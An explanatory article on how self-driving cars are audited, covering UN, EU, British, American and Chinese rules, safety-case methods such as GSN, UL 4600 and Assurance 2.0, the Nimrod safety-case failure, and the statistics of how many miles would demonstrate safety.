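# Auditing self-driving cars: why safety and ethical compliance are hard to verify

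## What does it mean to audit a self-driving car, and against which rules?

A self-driving car does all the driving for part or all of a journey, without human supervision. The hardware and software that do this are called its automated driving system, or ADS. Companies such as Waymo already carry passengers this way in American cities, and somebody has to judge whether the cars are safe. In an audit, a reviewer does this systematically by comparing the car, the company or the company's evidence with a set of rules and reporting where they fall short. The reviewer may work for a government authority, a testing firm or the company itself, though an audit by the company is less reassuring.

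Most of these systems repeat the same steps many times a second. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) collect raw data, and software uses the data to locate and identify things around the car, such as a cyclist, a parked van or a red light. Other software predicts where each moving thing will be over the next few seconds. A planner then picks a path and a speed, and a controller carries out the plan through the steering, brakes and motor. Each step can fail in its own way. A car may hit a pedestrian because the sensors missed her, or because the software detected her but wrongly predicted that she would stop at the kerb. Having separate steps makes it easier for an auditor to find out which one failed. Some newer "end-to-end" systems use a single AI model for the whole task. In an October 2026 paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation,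 Japan's delegation to the UN talks warned that such systems make it hard to trace the root cause of a crash.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, defines an automated driving system (ADS) as hardware and software that can perform the entire "dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis. That task includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, reacting to events, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination.

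The same definition ties every ADS to an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather, times of day and other conditions in which the system is designed to drive. One company's ODD might be the mapped streets of a single city, day and night, but never in snow. Any claim that the car is safe applies only within its ODD. An auditor therefore also has to ask what the car does when conditions move outside the ODD, such as when snow starts during a trip. Usually, it should bring itself to a safe stop.

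Driver assistance is different from self-driving, even when the two look the same to a passenger. SAE International, an engineering body, sorts driving automation into numbered levels. At Level 2 the car steers and brakes, but the human has to watch the road throughout. At Level 3 the system drives, but the human must take over on request. At Level 4 the system needs no human fallback inside its ODD. In March 2026 the US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings on two fatal crashes of Level 2 vehicles and blamed drivers who had relied too heavily on the automation, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a law firm's survey of American rules. An audit of a Level 2 car therefore has to assess the driver and the system together. A Level 4 car has no driver to blame, so the company that runs it bears the whole burden of proving that the system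 is safe.

### Four checks that share a name

People use the word "audit" for at least four activities, and a company can do well in one of them and badly in another.

In a process audit, the reviewer examines the company's procedures and whether staff follow them. For example, the reviewer checks whether a procedure for near misses sets out who hears of them, who analyses them and who can take cars off the road, and whether records show that staff still follow it when a launch date is close. Together, such procedures make up the company's safety management system. A process audit is the only check that bears on future software, since the same people will build the next version in much the same way. But an auditor can complete it without seeing the car drive, and a company with exemplary procedures can still ship software that brakes late.

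A safety case is the developer's written argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. A reviewer looks for gaps, such as a hazard missing from the list or a claim about rain supported by a dry-weather test, and can notice dangers that no test covered. But the developer wrote the argument and chose the evidence, so a reviewer with no independent data will struggle to tell whether relevant evidence was left out.

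Testing the vehicle on a track, on public roads or in simulation gives more direct evidence. One failure can establish that the car has a problem, but a pass covers only the situation tested and perhaps very similar ones. If the angle of the sun or the speed of a cyclist changes, the testers have to argue that the result still applies, or test again.

In-service monitoring begins once the car is on the road. The company collects data on crashes and other safety events and reports them to the authority. In May 2026 the US federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into the robotaxi developer Avride based on such reports and video footage. According to Covington, the agency was concerned about how the system changed lanes, responded to other vehicles and handled stationary objects partly blocking the lane. Real traffic provides better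 evidence than any earlier check, but by then people are already exposed to the risk.

Monitoring also depends on what companies have to count. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses self-driving cars in the state, used to collect reports of "disengagements", meaning each time a test car left autonomous mode. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for its 2026 rules concluded that the figure gave no meaningful insight into safety, because it mixed precautionary takeovers with real malfunctions. The DMV now asks for a narrower report of system failures.

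### The UN rules, the EU and Britain

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) approved the first global rules for automated driving systems. It approved two parallel texts because countries regulate cars under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement based on type approval. Under that agreement, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone may sell or use it, and other member countries recognise the approval. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes countries outside the 1958 system, such as the United States, and does not provide for mutual recognition of approvals.

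The global text combines all four kinds of check. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must run a safety management system, validate the ADS in simulation, on test tracks and in the real world, document a safety case, and monitor and report on the vehicles after deployment. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* adds that outsiders must audit the management system, simulation tools must meet credibility criteria, and each vehicle must carry a recorder for safety-relevant data.

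As of December 2026, Regulation No. 185 is not in force. UN News reported in June that the rules would take effect in about a month, but the regulation is still a draft in the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July. It will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months, so the earliest it can be adopted is the end of January 2027. The US delegation supported the global text, but Covington points out that it has no legal force in the United States until NHTSA writes it into American rules, a process the firm calls lengthy and uncertain.

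The EU has had its own type approval for driverless vehicles since 2022. It covers vehicles that serve a predefined area, vehicles that run a fixed route between hubs, and automated valet parking, where the car parks itself. An applicant must in effect submit a safety case, made up of a "safety concept", a statement that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risks, and an account of how the company tested it.

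The EU has deliberately kept its scheme small. Under the exemptions that made driverless vehicles possible, a manufacturer can register no more than 1,500 vehicles of a type per year. In *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), the European Commission judged the technology ready for unlimited numbers only for valet parking, and added technical requirements for that use. Member states also keep the right to regulate how driverless vehicles operate in traffic. Germany had already gone further in 2021 with a law that includes an ethical clause against weighing lives by personal characteristics.

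Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers can authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without a human monitoring it. A named company is then responsible for how it drives. Ministers must also publish safety principles aimed at making these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act leaves the form of the evidence to later regulations, so it does not itself require a safety case. In 2025 the government set the second half of 2027 as its target for implementing the full scheme.

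### The United States and China

Under American federal law, by contrast, the manufacturer itself certifies that a vehicle meets the federal safety standards, and NHTSA investigates afterwards if something looks wrong. Those standards mostly concern equipment. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to drop the requirement for hand- or foot-operated brake controls in vehicles that no human will ever drive, while keeping the required stopping distances. The agency, as quoted by Covington, calls whether the car brakes at the right moment in traffic "an independent question relating to Automated Driving System (ADS) performance". No federal standard currently covers this, so a driverless car can comply with every federal brake rule without anyone in government having checked when it brakes.

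Federal law does not require a safety case either. Since 2017 NHTSA has encouraged developers to publish voluntary self-assessments, which it neither approves nor comments on. In June 2026 it withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary national programme, after industry comments suggested that few companies would join and safety advocates complained that a voluntary scheme was too weak. In July Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the administration was developing safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. According to GlobalAutoRegs, on 31 July NHTSA began collecting comments on new guidance that may include chapters on safety cases and safety management systems. This guidance will also be voluntary, and the comment period runs to July 2027.

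Two bills in Congress would create a legal duty. The SELF DRIVE Act, which would cover passenger cars, cleared a House subcommittee in February by 12 votes to 11, according to Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). It would stop states from keeping out a system if the manufacturer has developed a safety case for it. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, told a hearing that nothing in the draft required companies to submit those safety cases routinely to the regulator, Smart Cities Dive reported. This is a serious objection because an outside auditor cannot examine a safety case that the developer keeps private, though writing one may still make the engineers more careful.

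The other bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, deals with trucks, buses and other commercial vehicles. It would require manufacturers to show through a safety case that the vehicle performs at least as safely as a human-driven one. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes the bill's terms, but its title is premature, because only a House committee had passed the bill, by 62 votes to 2. As of mid-June, the full House had not voted on either bill.

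Under rules that the California DMV finalised on 28 April 2026, a company moves through three permits: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. Each testing stage requires 50,000 miles for most light vehicles. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that this is far less than the hundreds of millions of miles that proving safety statistically could take.

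The safety case is the larger change. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* calls for a comprehensive description of one, with evidence on functional safety, safety of the intended function, AI safety, cybersecurity and operational safety. The DMV may bring in third-party experts to review it. Reviewers will start from a description of the evidence because the DMV considered the full underlying material too technical and voluminous to demand. Before granting a deployment permit, the DMV must be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk". The rules don't define that phrase, as Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes. EU law defines it as risk above that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations, but doesn't give a number.

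China published its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 automated driving systems, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027, and the industry ministry will enforce it through type approval. *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, from SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards, describes three layers of verification: a review of the company's safety capability, an audit of its "safety dossier", and third-party confirmatory tests in simulation, on proving grounds and on roads. An earlier summary, IGARR's *China* (2026), calls the dossier a "safety case", so China appears to require a safety case.

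A draft revision of China's road traffic law would also require automated vehicles to pass a test of compliance with traffic rules, run by a qualified testing institution, before they could be produced or imported. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a running online guide, reports that a separate mandatory standard setting out such a test went to public consultation in September.

### Why the UN rules set few pass marks

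Traditional vehicle regulation typically sets numerical limits, such as the maximum distance a car may take to stop from a given speed. The UN's new texts contain far fewer of these limits. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 in March 2026 that the texts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*.

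There are decent reasons for this. Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, trucks and some small four-wheelers, each in whatever operating conditions (the ODD) the manufacturer declares, and no single set of thresholds suits both a slow campus shuttle and a motorway truck. Tests can also cover only a small fraction of what happens in traffic, and if they are fixed and public, developers can tune their systems to pass them. In 2022, the European Commission cited complexity as its reason for supplementing tests with the manufacturer's own documentation.

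Detailed tests become practical only when the task is very narrow, as with valet parking. The EU's 2026 rules for it cap the speed at 30 km/h and list specific tests, such as placing an object behind a curve or just past the top of a downward ramp. Even then, the approval authority has to set the pass/fail criteria.

Where the law supplies no threshold, the developer has to choose a yardstick and defend the choice. Five industry standards come up again and again:

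- ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a failed sensor or a software error.
- ISO 21448 deals with inadequate performance without any fault, as when a working camera misses a pedestrian in low sun.
- ISO/PAS 8800 deals with the safety of AI components in road vehicles.
- ISO 34502 sets out how to evaluate safety with scenarios, which are described traffic situations such as a car cutting in.
- UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should address.

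None of them is sufficient on its own. The California DMV accepted that no overarching safety standard exists for automated driving, so it asks developers to state which standards and methods they applied.

Assessing a safety case is much harder than reading a stopping distance off an instrument. The assessor has to decide whether a simulator is a good enough stand-in for the road, whether the list of hazards is complete, and whether the remaining risk is tolerable, and must be willing to reject a large manufacturer's case. These judgments require knowledge of software, statistics and traffic, and two competent assessors may still disagree in good faith.

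Mutual recognition makes each authority's judgement matter more, because one approval can allow a car onto the roads of many countries. At a UN meeting in January 2026, Switzerland's representative asked whether the draft's requirements on the competence of approval authorities would also bind countries that only receive an approval. The British representative replied that they would apply only to the authority granting it (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A receiving country may therefore rely on a judgement that it lacks the staff to check.

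The UN's working party on automated vehicles has tried to reduce disagreement over what the rules mean. In September 2026 it adopted a non-binding guidance document on how to interpret them, and in October it began workshops where authorities and industry can compare their readings. Some basic terms are still unsettled. In May the campaign group Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as "other road users". The experts noted that the draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, but some wondered whether the new definition would require a car to respond to insects, and they postponed the question to a later session. In November seven delegations, including the United States, China and the EU, asked for authority to amend both UN texts, with final drafts due by January 2029.

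## What must a safety case show, and how can a reviewer find its weak points?

Since the new rules contain few pass marks, an assessor has to judge whether the developer's own argument holds up. A safety case consists of claims, evidence and argument. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the car detects pedestrians at night". Evidence is a record that bears on a claim, such as a test report or a log from the road. The argument is the reasoning that connects them. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) explains that people writing a safety case divide each claim into smaller ones until they can support every one directly with evidence.

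A safety case rarely amounts to proof. Most safety arguments are inductive, which means that true premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. A thousand successful brake tests make it likely, but not certain, that the brakes will work next time. So a reviewer can accept all the evidence and still reject the conclusion because the evidence doesn't support it strongly enough.

Engineers often draw the argument as a tree. A widely used notation for this is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. The "goals" are the claims, with the main one at the top. "Strategies" explain how a goal divides into smaller goals, for instance by taking each type of road user in turn. "Solutions" at the bottom point to the evidence. Authors can also attach context, such as the car's ODD. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard*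 (2021), maintained by SCSC, a British club of safety engineers, defines the symbols.

The tree makes it easy for a reviewer to follow a branch down and spot a claim with nothing underneath it. But it doesn't show whether a test report supports the claim above it, so someone has to read the report to find out.

### What UL 4600 asks for

UL 4600, published by the American standards body UL, lists the topics that a safety case must cover, including risk analysis, testing, the tools used in development, data integrity, maintenance over the vehicle's life, and how passengers and other non-drivers interact with the car. It contains long lists of prompts to help developers notice what they may have missed. Developers must keep a log of hazards, but may use any reasonable method to find them. According to UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, the requirements are "necessary, but possibly not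 sufficient", and design teams should add whatever else matters for their vehicle.

UL 4600 leaves others to decide how safe a self-driving car has to be. UL states that the standard sets no acceptable level of risk, and no ethical requirements for how the product behaves or when a company may release it. "We're not standardizing the product," Phil Koopman, the engineer who led the drafting, told Mobility Engineering for *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. One reason is that the technology keeps changing, so a standard tied to one design would soon be out of date. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a report by the engineering firm HORIBA MIRA and its partners for Britain's transport department, similarly recommended that developers of low-speed automated vehicles argue safety separately for each system and deployment, without a universal number for acceptable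 risk.

The checking is also lighter than one might expect. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by a principal contributor to the standard, explains that the assessor must be independent but may work for the same company. The assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable, while the deeper technical assessment draws on the development team's expertise. The company does not have to show the case to anyone outside. A claim of conformance to UL 4600 is therefore decent evidence that the developer has considered the right topics, but much weaker evidence that the car drives well.

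### A pedestrian between parked cars

A reviewer should object if a developer claims that its car will not hit a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars at night in rain, because no car could meet that claim. At 40 km/h, neither a human nor a computer can stop for someone who appears two metres ahead.

So the developer narrows the claim. On streets where the car drives at up to 40 km/h, in rain up to a stated intensity, it will stop for any pedestrian who comes into view at least 15 metres ahead. For anyone closer, it will brake as hard as it can. The developer then divides the 15-metre claim into parts and attaches evidence to each. (The figures are invented for illustration.)

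| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The software detects a person within 0.3 seconds of the person coming into view. | Recordings from the fleet in which staff have labelled every pedestrian |
| Within another 0.2 seconds, it predicts that the person will enter the lane and starts to brake. | Several thousand simulated step-outs |
| The brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second, every second. | Brake tests on a track |
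| The car recognises rain that is too heavy for it and stops somewhere safe. | Logs from rainy trips |
| Together, these are enough to stop the car within 15 metres. | A hazard analysis and a stopping-distance calculation |

The stopping distance is *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before braking and *a* the deceleration. At 40 km/h the car covers 11.1 metres per second, so it travels 5.6 metres during the half-second delay and another 8.8 metres while braking. The total is 14.4 metres, which is just short enough.

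The reviewer then opens the brake report and finds that the brakes were tested on a dry track. If the car can decelerate at only 5 metres per second squared on a wet road, it needs 17.9 metres to stop and would hit a pedestrian 15 metres ahead at about 19 km/h.

The reviewer has found a defeater, which is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. Here the problem is an unstated assumption about grip. Such assumptions are easy to miss because they seem too obvious to write down. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of an infrared camera that detects workers only if enough body heat gets through their clothes. A car with a thermal camera would depend on the same assumption to detect a pedestrian in a thick, soaked coat.

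The recordings may also fail to represent the situation in the claim. Suppose they contain 50,000 pedestrians, but only twelve who step out from behind a parked car at night in rain. The software could miss all twelve and still detect more than 99.9% of the total. Location matters too. HORIBA MIRA's report recommends doing much of the testing on the actual route. Under its approach, tests in Greenwich and Coventry would not justify approving a service in Milton Keynes.

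A test can also measure something other than what the claim is about. Suppose the camera takes ten images a second and a pedestrian stays in view for five seconds. If the software misses the pedestrian in the first five images and gets the next 45 right, it scores 90%. But the claim was about how quickly the software detects someone, and here it took half a second, during which the car travels 5.6 metres. The simulated step-outs could have a similar flaw. If the simulator gives the planning software a perfect list of nearby objects, the simulation tests planning but not detection.

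Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025) argue in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* that test results count as evidence only if the developer has validated the tools used to produce them, including simulated sensors and the objects that block the view on a test track. If radar passes through a mock parked car more easily than through a real one, the test car gets an early warning that it wouldn't get on the street.

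Even a count of collisions can mislead, because a car may fail to notice a pedestrian who happens to stay on the pavement. HORIBA MIRA recommends recording this as a near miss. This also makes testing more efficient, since testers can find the flaw without waiting for a collision.

The last row of the table deserves the most suspicion because it draws a conclusion about the whole from its parts. Rain can slow detection and lengthen braking at the same time, and a developer who tests detection and braking separately will miss the combined effect. The list also leaves out what happens if a camera fails, or if the car swerves and hits a cyclist.

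When a reviewer raises a defeater, the developer can answer it with new evidence, change the car, narrow the claim or openly accept the remaining risk. A fairly simple fix in this example is to make the car slow to 30 km/h beside parked cars in rain, which cuts its wet stopping distance to 11.1 metres. The developer then has to support a new sub-claim that the car really does slow down.

### Waymo's method

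Waymo has published the method behind its safety case, but not the case itself. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) describe the method from inside the company in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, which they call "a methods paper, not a results paper".

The main claim in Waymo's safety case is the absence of unreasonable risk. To assess the case's credibility, Waymo's staff work down from this claim, asking whether each criterion for acceptable performance is reasonable and whether the criteria together support the claim. They also work up from the evidence, asking whether it comes from rigorous work and covers enough situations. Finally, they use monitoring and internal audits to check that the company does what the case describes.

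One example is Waymo's collision-avoidance testing, which requires the company's system to perform at least as well as a computer model of an attentive human driver, across groups of scenarios and types of road user. Waymo acknowledges that the method covers only conflicts that someone else starts, and only while the system is working normally, and that it gives weaker evidence about the most severe crashes. The method could cover a pedestrian who steps into the road, but Waymo would need evidence from another method for the same event with a broken sensor.

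Waymo writes its arguments in tables instead of drawing a tree. Each row has a claim, a link to evidence, and columns for limitations and counter-arguments. The writers must note which alternatives they rejected and why. The people who write the case did not develop the methods it describes. Experts inside the company, including the owners of each method, then review it, and another internal reviewer looks for bias.

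This is a sensible design, and the extra columns give a reviewer somewhere to start. But every reviewer in the 2023 account works for Waymo, although the testing firm TÜV SÜD has since audited the programme. The counter-argument column also has a weakness, because it records objections that the authors rejected. An outside reviewer would want to know which objections succeeded and what Waymo changed as a result. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that a well-made argument does not imply a good driving system.

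### Assurance 2.0

A newer approach, Assurance 2.0, makes defeaters a formal part of the case. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), who created it, want developers to search hard for defeaters while they build the case, and to record each one with its resolution so that reviewers don't have to repeat the search. The ideal is a case so thoroughly challenged that no credible new information would overturn it, a standard that is extremely hard to meet for a car in open traffic.

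The approach also limits the kinds of step an argument can take. There are five, and the pedestrian example could use all of them:

- *Concretion* makes a vague claim specific. "Safe around pedestrians" becomes "stops for a pedestrian who appears 15 metres ahead".
- *Substitution* replaces one claim with another that is equivalent or more useful, such as "detects the test dummy" for "detects a person".
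- *Decomposition* divides a claim into parts, as in the table above.
- *Calculation* derives a claim from numbers, as with the stopping distance.
- *Evidence incorporation* goes from a document to a fact about the world, for example from "the report gives 5 metres per second squared" to "the car brakes at that rate".

Authors can justify a step with a "side claim". In the dummy example, the side claim would be that the dummy looks like a person to every sensor on the car. A reviewer can then ask for evidence on that point. In an ordinary tree, the authors might never have written it down.

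Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, applied Assurance 2.0 to the end-to-end software of Wayve, a British developer. One author works at Wayve and the others at the University of Warwick. They divided the top claim into three phases (setting requirements, testing, and monitoring after launch) and then into 15 stages of work. For each stage they examined the people, tools, methods, materials and organisation involved, and how to measure the quality of each. This produces at least 150 sub-cases, not counting defeaters, so the team moved the work into spreadsheets.

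The framework should make it harder to forget a whole area of work, but the published extracts contain little evidence about driving. To support the claim that the right people did the testing, the developer provides their CVs, which someone checks against a list of qualifications. The evidence for monitoring after launch is documented techniques and audit reports. This is close to a process audit and has the same weakness. The published worksheets also have no column for defeaters, which is odd because they are the main innovation of Assurance 2.0. Chen and colleagues accept that their qualitative measures of confidence are not enough for complex evidence.

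### The Nimrod and the case against safety cases

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel reached a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished the aircraft's safety case the year before, with the defence firm QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official inquiry, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave (2009), the barrister who led the inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review*.

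*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes the failures of the Nimrod safety case. It left 40% of the risks without proper mitigation, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. It did not address the lack of a fire-suppression system in the bay where the fire started, even though fuel and very hot pipes ran close together there. The crews and engineers who worked with the Nimrod had no part in writing the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session.

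Behind all this was an assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who set out to document what they already believe tend to collect support for it. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson has long argued that safety cases invite this confirmation bias, because the author's task is to show that the system is safe. It seems a real danger for self-driving cars too, since a company that has driven millions of miles and wants to meet a launch date may assume its car is safe.

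The bias gets worse when engineers write the safety case after finishing the design, because a serious defeater then means an expensive redesign and they are tempted to explain it away. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) warns that cases written merely to satisfy a requirement for a document tend to appear late and then go unused. Britain has not solved this problem since the Nimrod. The UK Government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) still recommended that nuclear operators write safety cases for their own use and not as "a paper exercise for regulatory approval".

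Diagrams can make a weak safety argument look strong. Haddon-Cave describes GSN charts that were yards long, and warns that people take false comfort in complexity. He cites Tim Kelly, a York researcher who helped to develop the notation, on the "illusion of pictures", where coloured and hyperlinked charts make both writers and readers overconfident. For example, one box might state that the developer has acceptably mitigated all identified hazards, and refer to a long log. The difficult part of the argument is then in the log, which few readers will check.

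Another criticism is that small doubts about sub-claims can add up to a large doubt about the top claim. Suppose the top claim depends on ten sub-claims all being true, and a reviewer is 95% confident in each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. If the doubts might be related in some unknown way, the reviewer can conclude only that the chance is between 50% and 95%. None of these figures accounts for a necessary sub-claim that the safety case left out.

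Precise numbers can make this worse. A white paper by the software company BlackBerry QNX points out that rough guesses such as "about 60%" and "about 75%" can produce an overall confidence of 78.73662772635%, whose decimals mean nothing. But the paper also notes that without any numbers, nobody can test how much the conclusion depends on each guess. As a compromise, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest attaching probabilities only after checking that the reasoning is logically sound. They use these figures mainly for less critical systems and for weighing leftover doubts. That seems right, although it doesn't make the original guesses more accurate.

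### Replies to the critics

Defenders of safety cases accept much of this and argue that better practice can deal with it. One proposal is to have independent people write the case, as at Waymo. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser and failed anyway, which suggests that independence is not enough. Haddon-Cave recommended bringing the work in-house and giving front-line operators and maintainers a major role. Independence and in-house work are compatible if some people write the case and others challenge it. The writers need to know the system well, and the challengers need to be skilled at finding faults and have nothing to lose by reporting them.

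Another response is to record doubts about the argument, called defeaters, in the safety case itself. The 2021 version of GSN added symbols for challenges to an argument, and Waymo's tables and Assurance 2.0 serve the same purpose. Haddon-Cave would go further and rename safety cases "risk cases", so that authors start from what could go wrong. Recorded defeaters help a reviewer, but the developer still chooses which ones to record, so a case with no unresolved defeaters may be excellent or may not have been examined closely.

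The most promising reply, in some ways, is to keep testing the case after launch. Wagner and Carlan, of the safety company Edge Case Research, propose "live" safety cases that link each claim to current data. They distinguish evidence, which supports a claim, from safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would show that a claim may be false. In the pedestrian example, the indicator could be how long the software takes to detect people on rainy nights. If it often takes more than 0.3 seconds, the claim may be false, and the developer must find out why detection is slow and possibly ground the fleet. But developers have little of this data at launch, when confidence is lowest.

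### Do safety cases improve safety?

Nobody has good evidence for or against the value of safety cases. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reviewed the research in *Safety Cases* and concluded that the evidence for their value is poor. Their conclusion carries some weight because all three work at York, where much of the method comes from. The main study of effectiveness relied on published literature and interviews in which practitioners described their own work. Reports of successful projects were "little more than detailed anecdotes".

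The Nimrod inquiry provides one argument for safety cases. Haddon-Cave concluded, in a passage reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, that a safety case drawn up with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. That is plausible, since the danger came from fuel and hot pipes in the same part of the aircraft. But it is a counterfactual judgement about a single accident, and a careful inspection without a safety case might also have found the danger.

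Better evidence will be hard to get. Companies rarely publish their safety cases, and no company will develop the same car twice, with and without a safety case, to see which version kills fewer people. Habli and colleagues point out that most other safety methods lack such evidence too. They think safety cases should be compared with the alternatives, such as detailed standards that developers must follow. Safety cases cost money that could pay for other safety work, so a case that finds nothing may leave the car less safe than if the company had spent the money on that work.

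Habli and colleagues suggest that safety cases may work partly by making engineers understand their own system better. If so, developers who automate the slow manual work of writing them could lose some of the benefit.

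## How many miles of driving would prove a car safe?

A developer might hope to settle arguments over a safety case by showing that its car has driven many miles without killing anyone. How much this shows depends on how rare fatal crashes are, and is simple to calculate.

Suppose a car has the same small chance, *r*, of crashing in every mile. Its chance of getting through one mile is 1 − *r*, and its chance of getting through *n* miles is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is very close to exp(−*rn*). A car that crashes once per million miles on average therefore has about a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a crash, so a clean record of that length could easily be luck.

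To rule out luck at the usual standard of 95% confidence, the assessor needs a record so long that a car with rate *r* would manage it only 5% of the time. Since exp(−*rn*) equals 0.05 when *rn* is about 3, the number of event-free miles needed is

*n* ≈ 3 / *r*

This test is practical for crashes in general. According to Waymo, American police recorded about 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022, so roughly 1 million crash-free miles would show that a car does better. California requires 50,000 miles at each testing stage. Completing them without a crash would rule out only crash rates above 60 per million miles, about 18 times the human rate. Deaths are far rarer, at about 1.1 per 100 million miles, so a car would need to drive roughly 270 million miles without a death to pass the same test.

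Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, brought this argument into the debate over self-driving cars. Using a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they calculated that 275 million miles would be needed. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's fleet (later Waymo) had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" and would need other kinds of evidence.

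### After a death, or for a small improvement

The figure of 275 million miles assumes that nobody dies. If someone does, the assessor has to ask how often a car as dangerous as a human driver would get away with so few deaths, and the answer requires a longer record. A formula in the RAND study gives these totals:

| Deaths on the record | Miles needed to show a rate below the human one |
|---|---|
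| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

A car with one death in 435 million miles barely passes, even though that is only about a fifth of the human rate. A car that is truly twice as safe as a human driver has only a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, so failing that test is weak evidence that a car is dangerous.

Showing a small improvement is much harder. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if a car caused 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, it would have to drive more than 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating this at 95% confidence. That would take their 100 cars about 500 years. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the safer car about 99. The gap is 25, but chance alone typically moves the second number up or down by about 10, so with many fewer miles the gap would be too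 small to distinguish from chance. Demonstrating a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

### What 271 million miles have changed

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, about 200 times the Google total in the RAND study. Part of the study's pessimism is therefore out of date. Kalra and Paddock estimated that showing a 20% improvement would take 161 million miles for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes. Waymo has now passed both distances, and larger improvements take fewer miles to show. Mileage can therefore support firm conclusions about injuries, provided that the comparison with human drivers is fair.

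The fleet's total is close to the 275-million-mile benchmark for deaths, but Waymo says it has not driven enough to detect a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes, so it does not report them separately.

One difficulty is deciding which deaths to count. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). An assessor who counts every fatal crash involving the fleet would include his death, while one who counts only deaths the automated car caused might not. Because there are so few deaths, one such decision can add 160 million miles to the distance required. The assessor should set the rule before looking at the record and apply the same rule to human drivers.

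The human rate is also an imperfect benchmark. The 1.09 figure covers all American driving, including motorcycles, lorries and motorways, whereas Waymo's published comparisons cover city streets. The rate also changes over time. It was 1.73 in 1994, and each fall lengthens the test, because halving the benchmark doubles the miles needed.

Even so, a fleet the size of Waymo's, which drives millions of miles a week, could cover 578 million miles in a few years. If a car really causes 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, it has about an 87% chance of causing two deaths or fewer over that distance, which is few enough to pass.

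The test requires the car to carry passengers among other people. A car as dangerous as a human driver would kill three people on average over 275 million miles, so passing the test can't be a condition for allowing the car on the road. Kalra and Paddock accepted that it might not be possible to establish safety before release, and recommended pilot schemes and rules that regulators revise as the evidence comes in.

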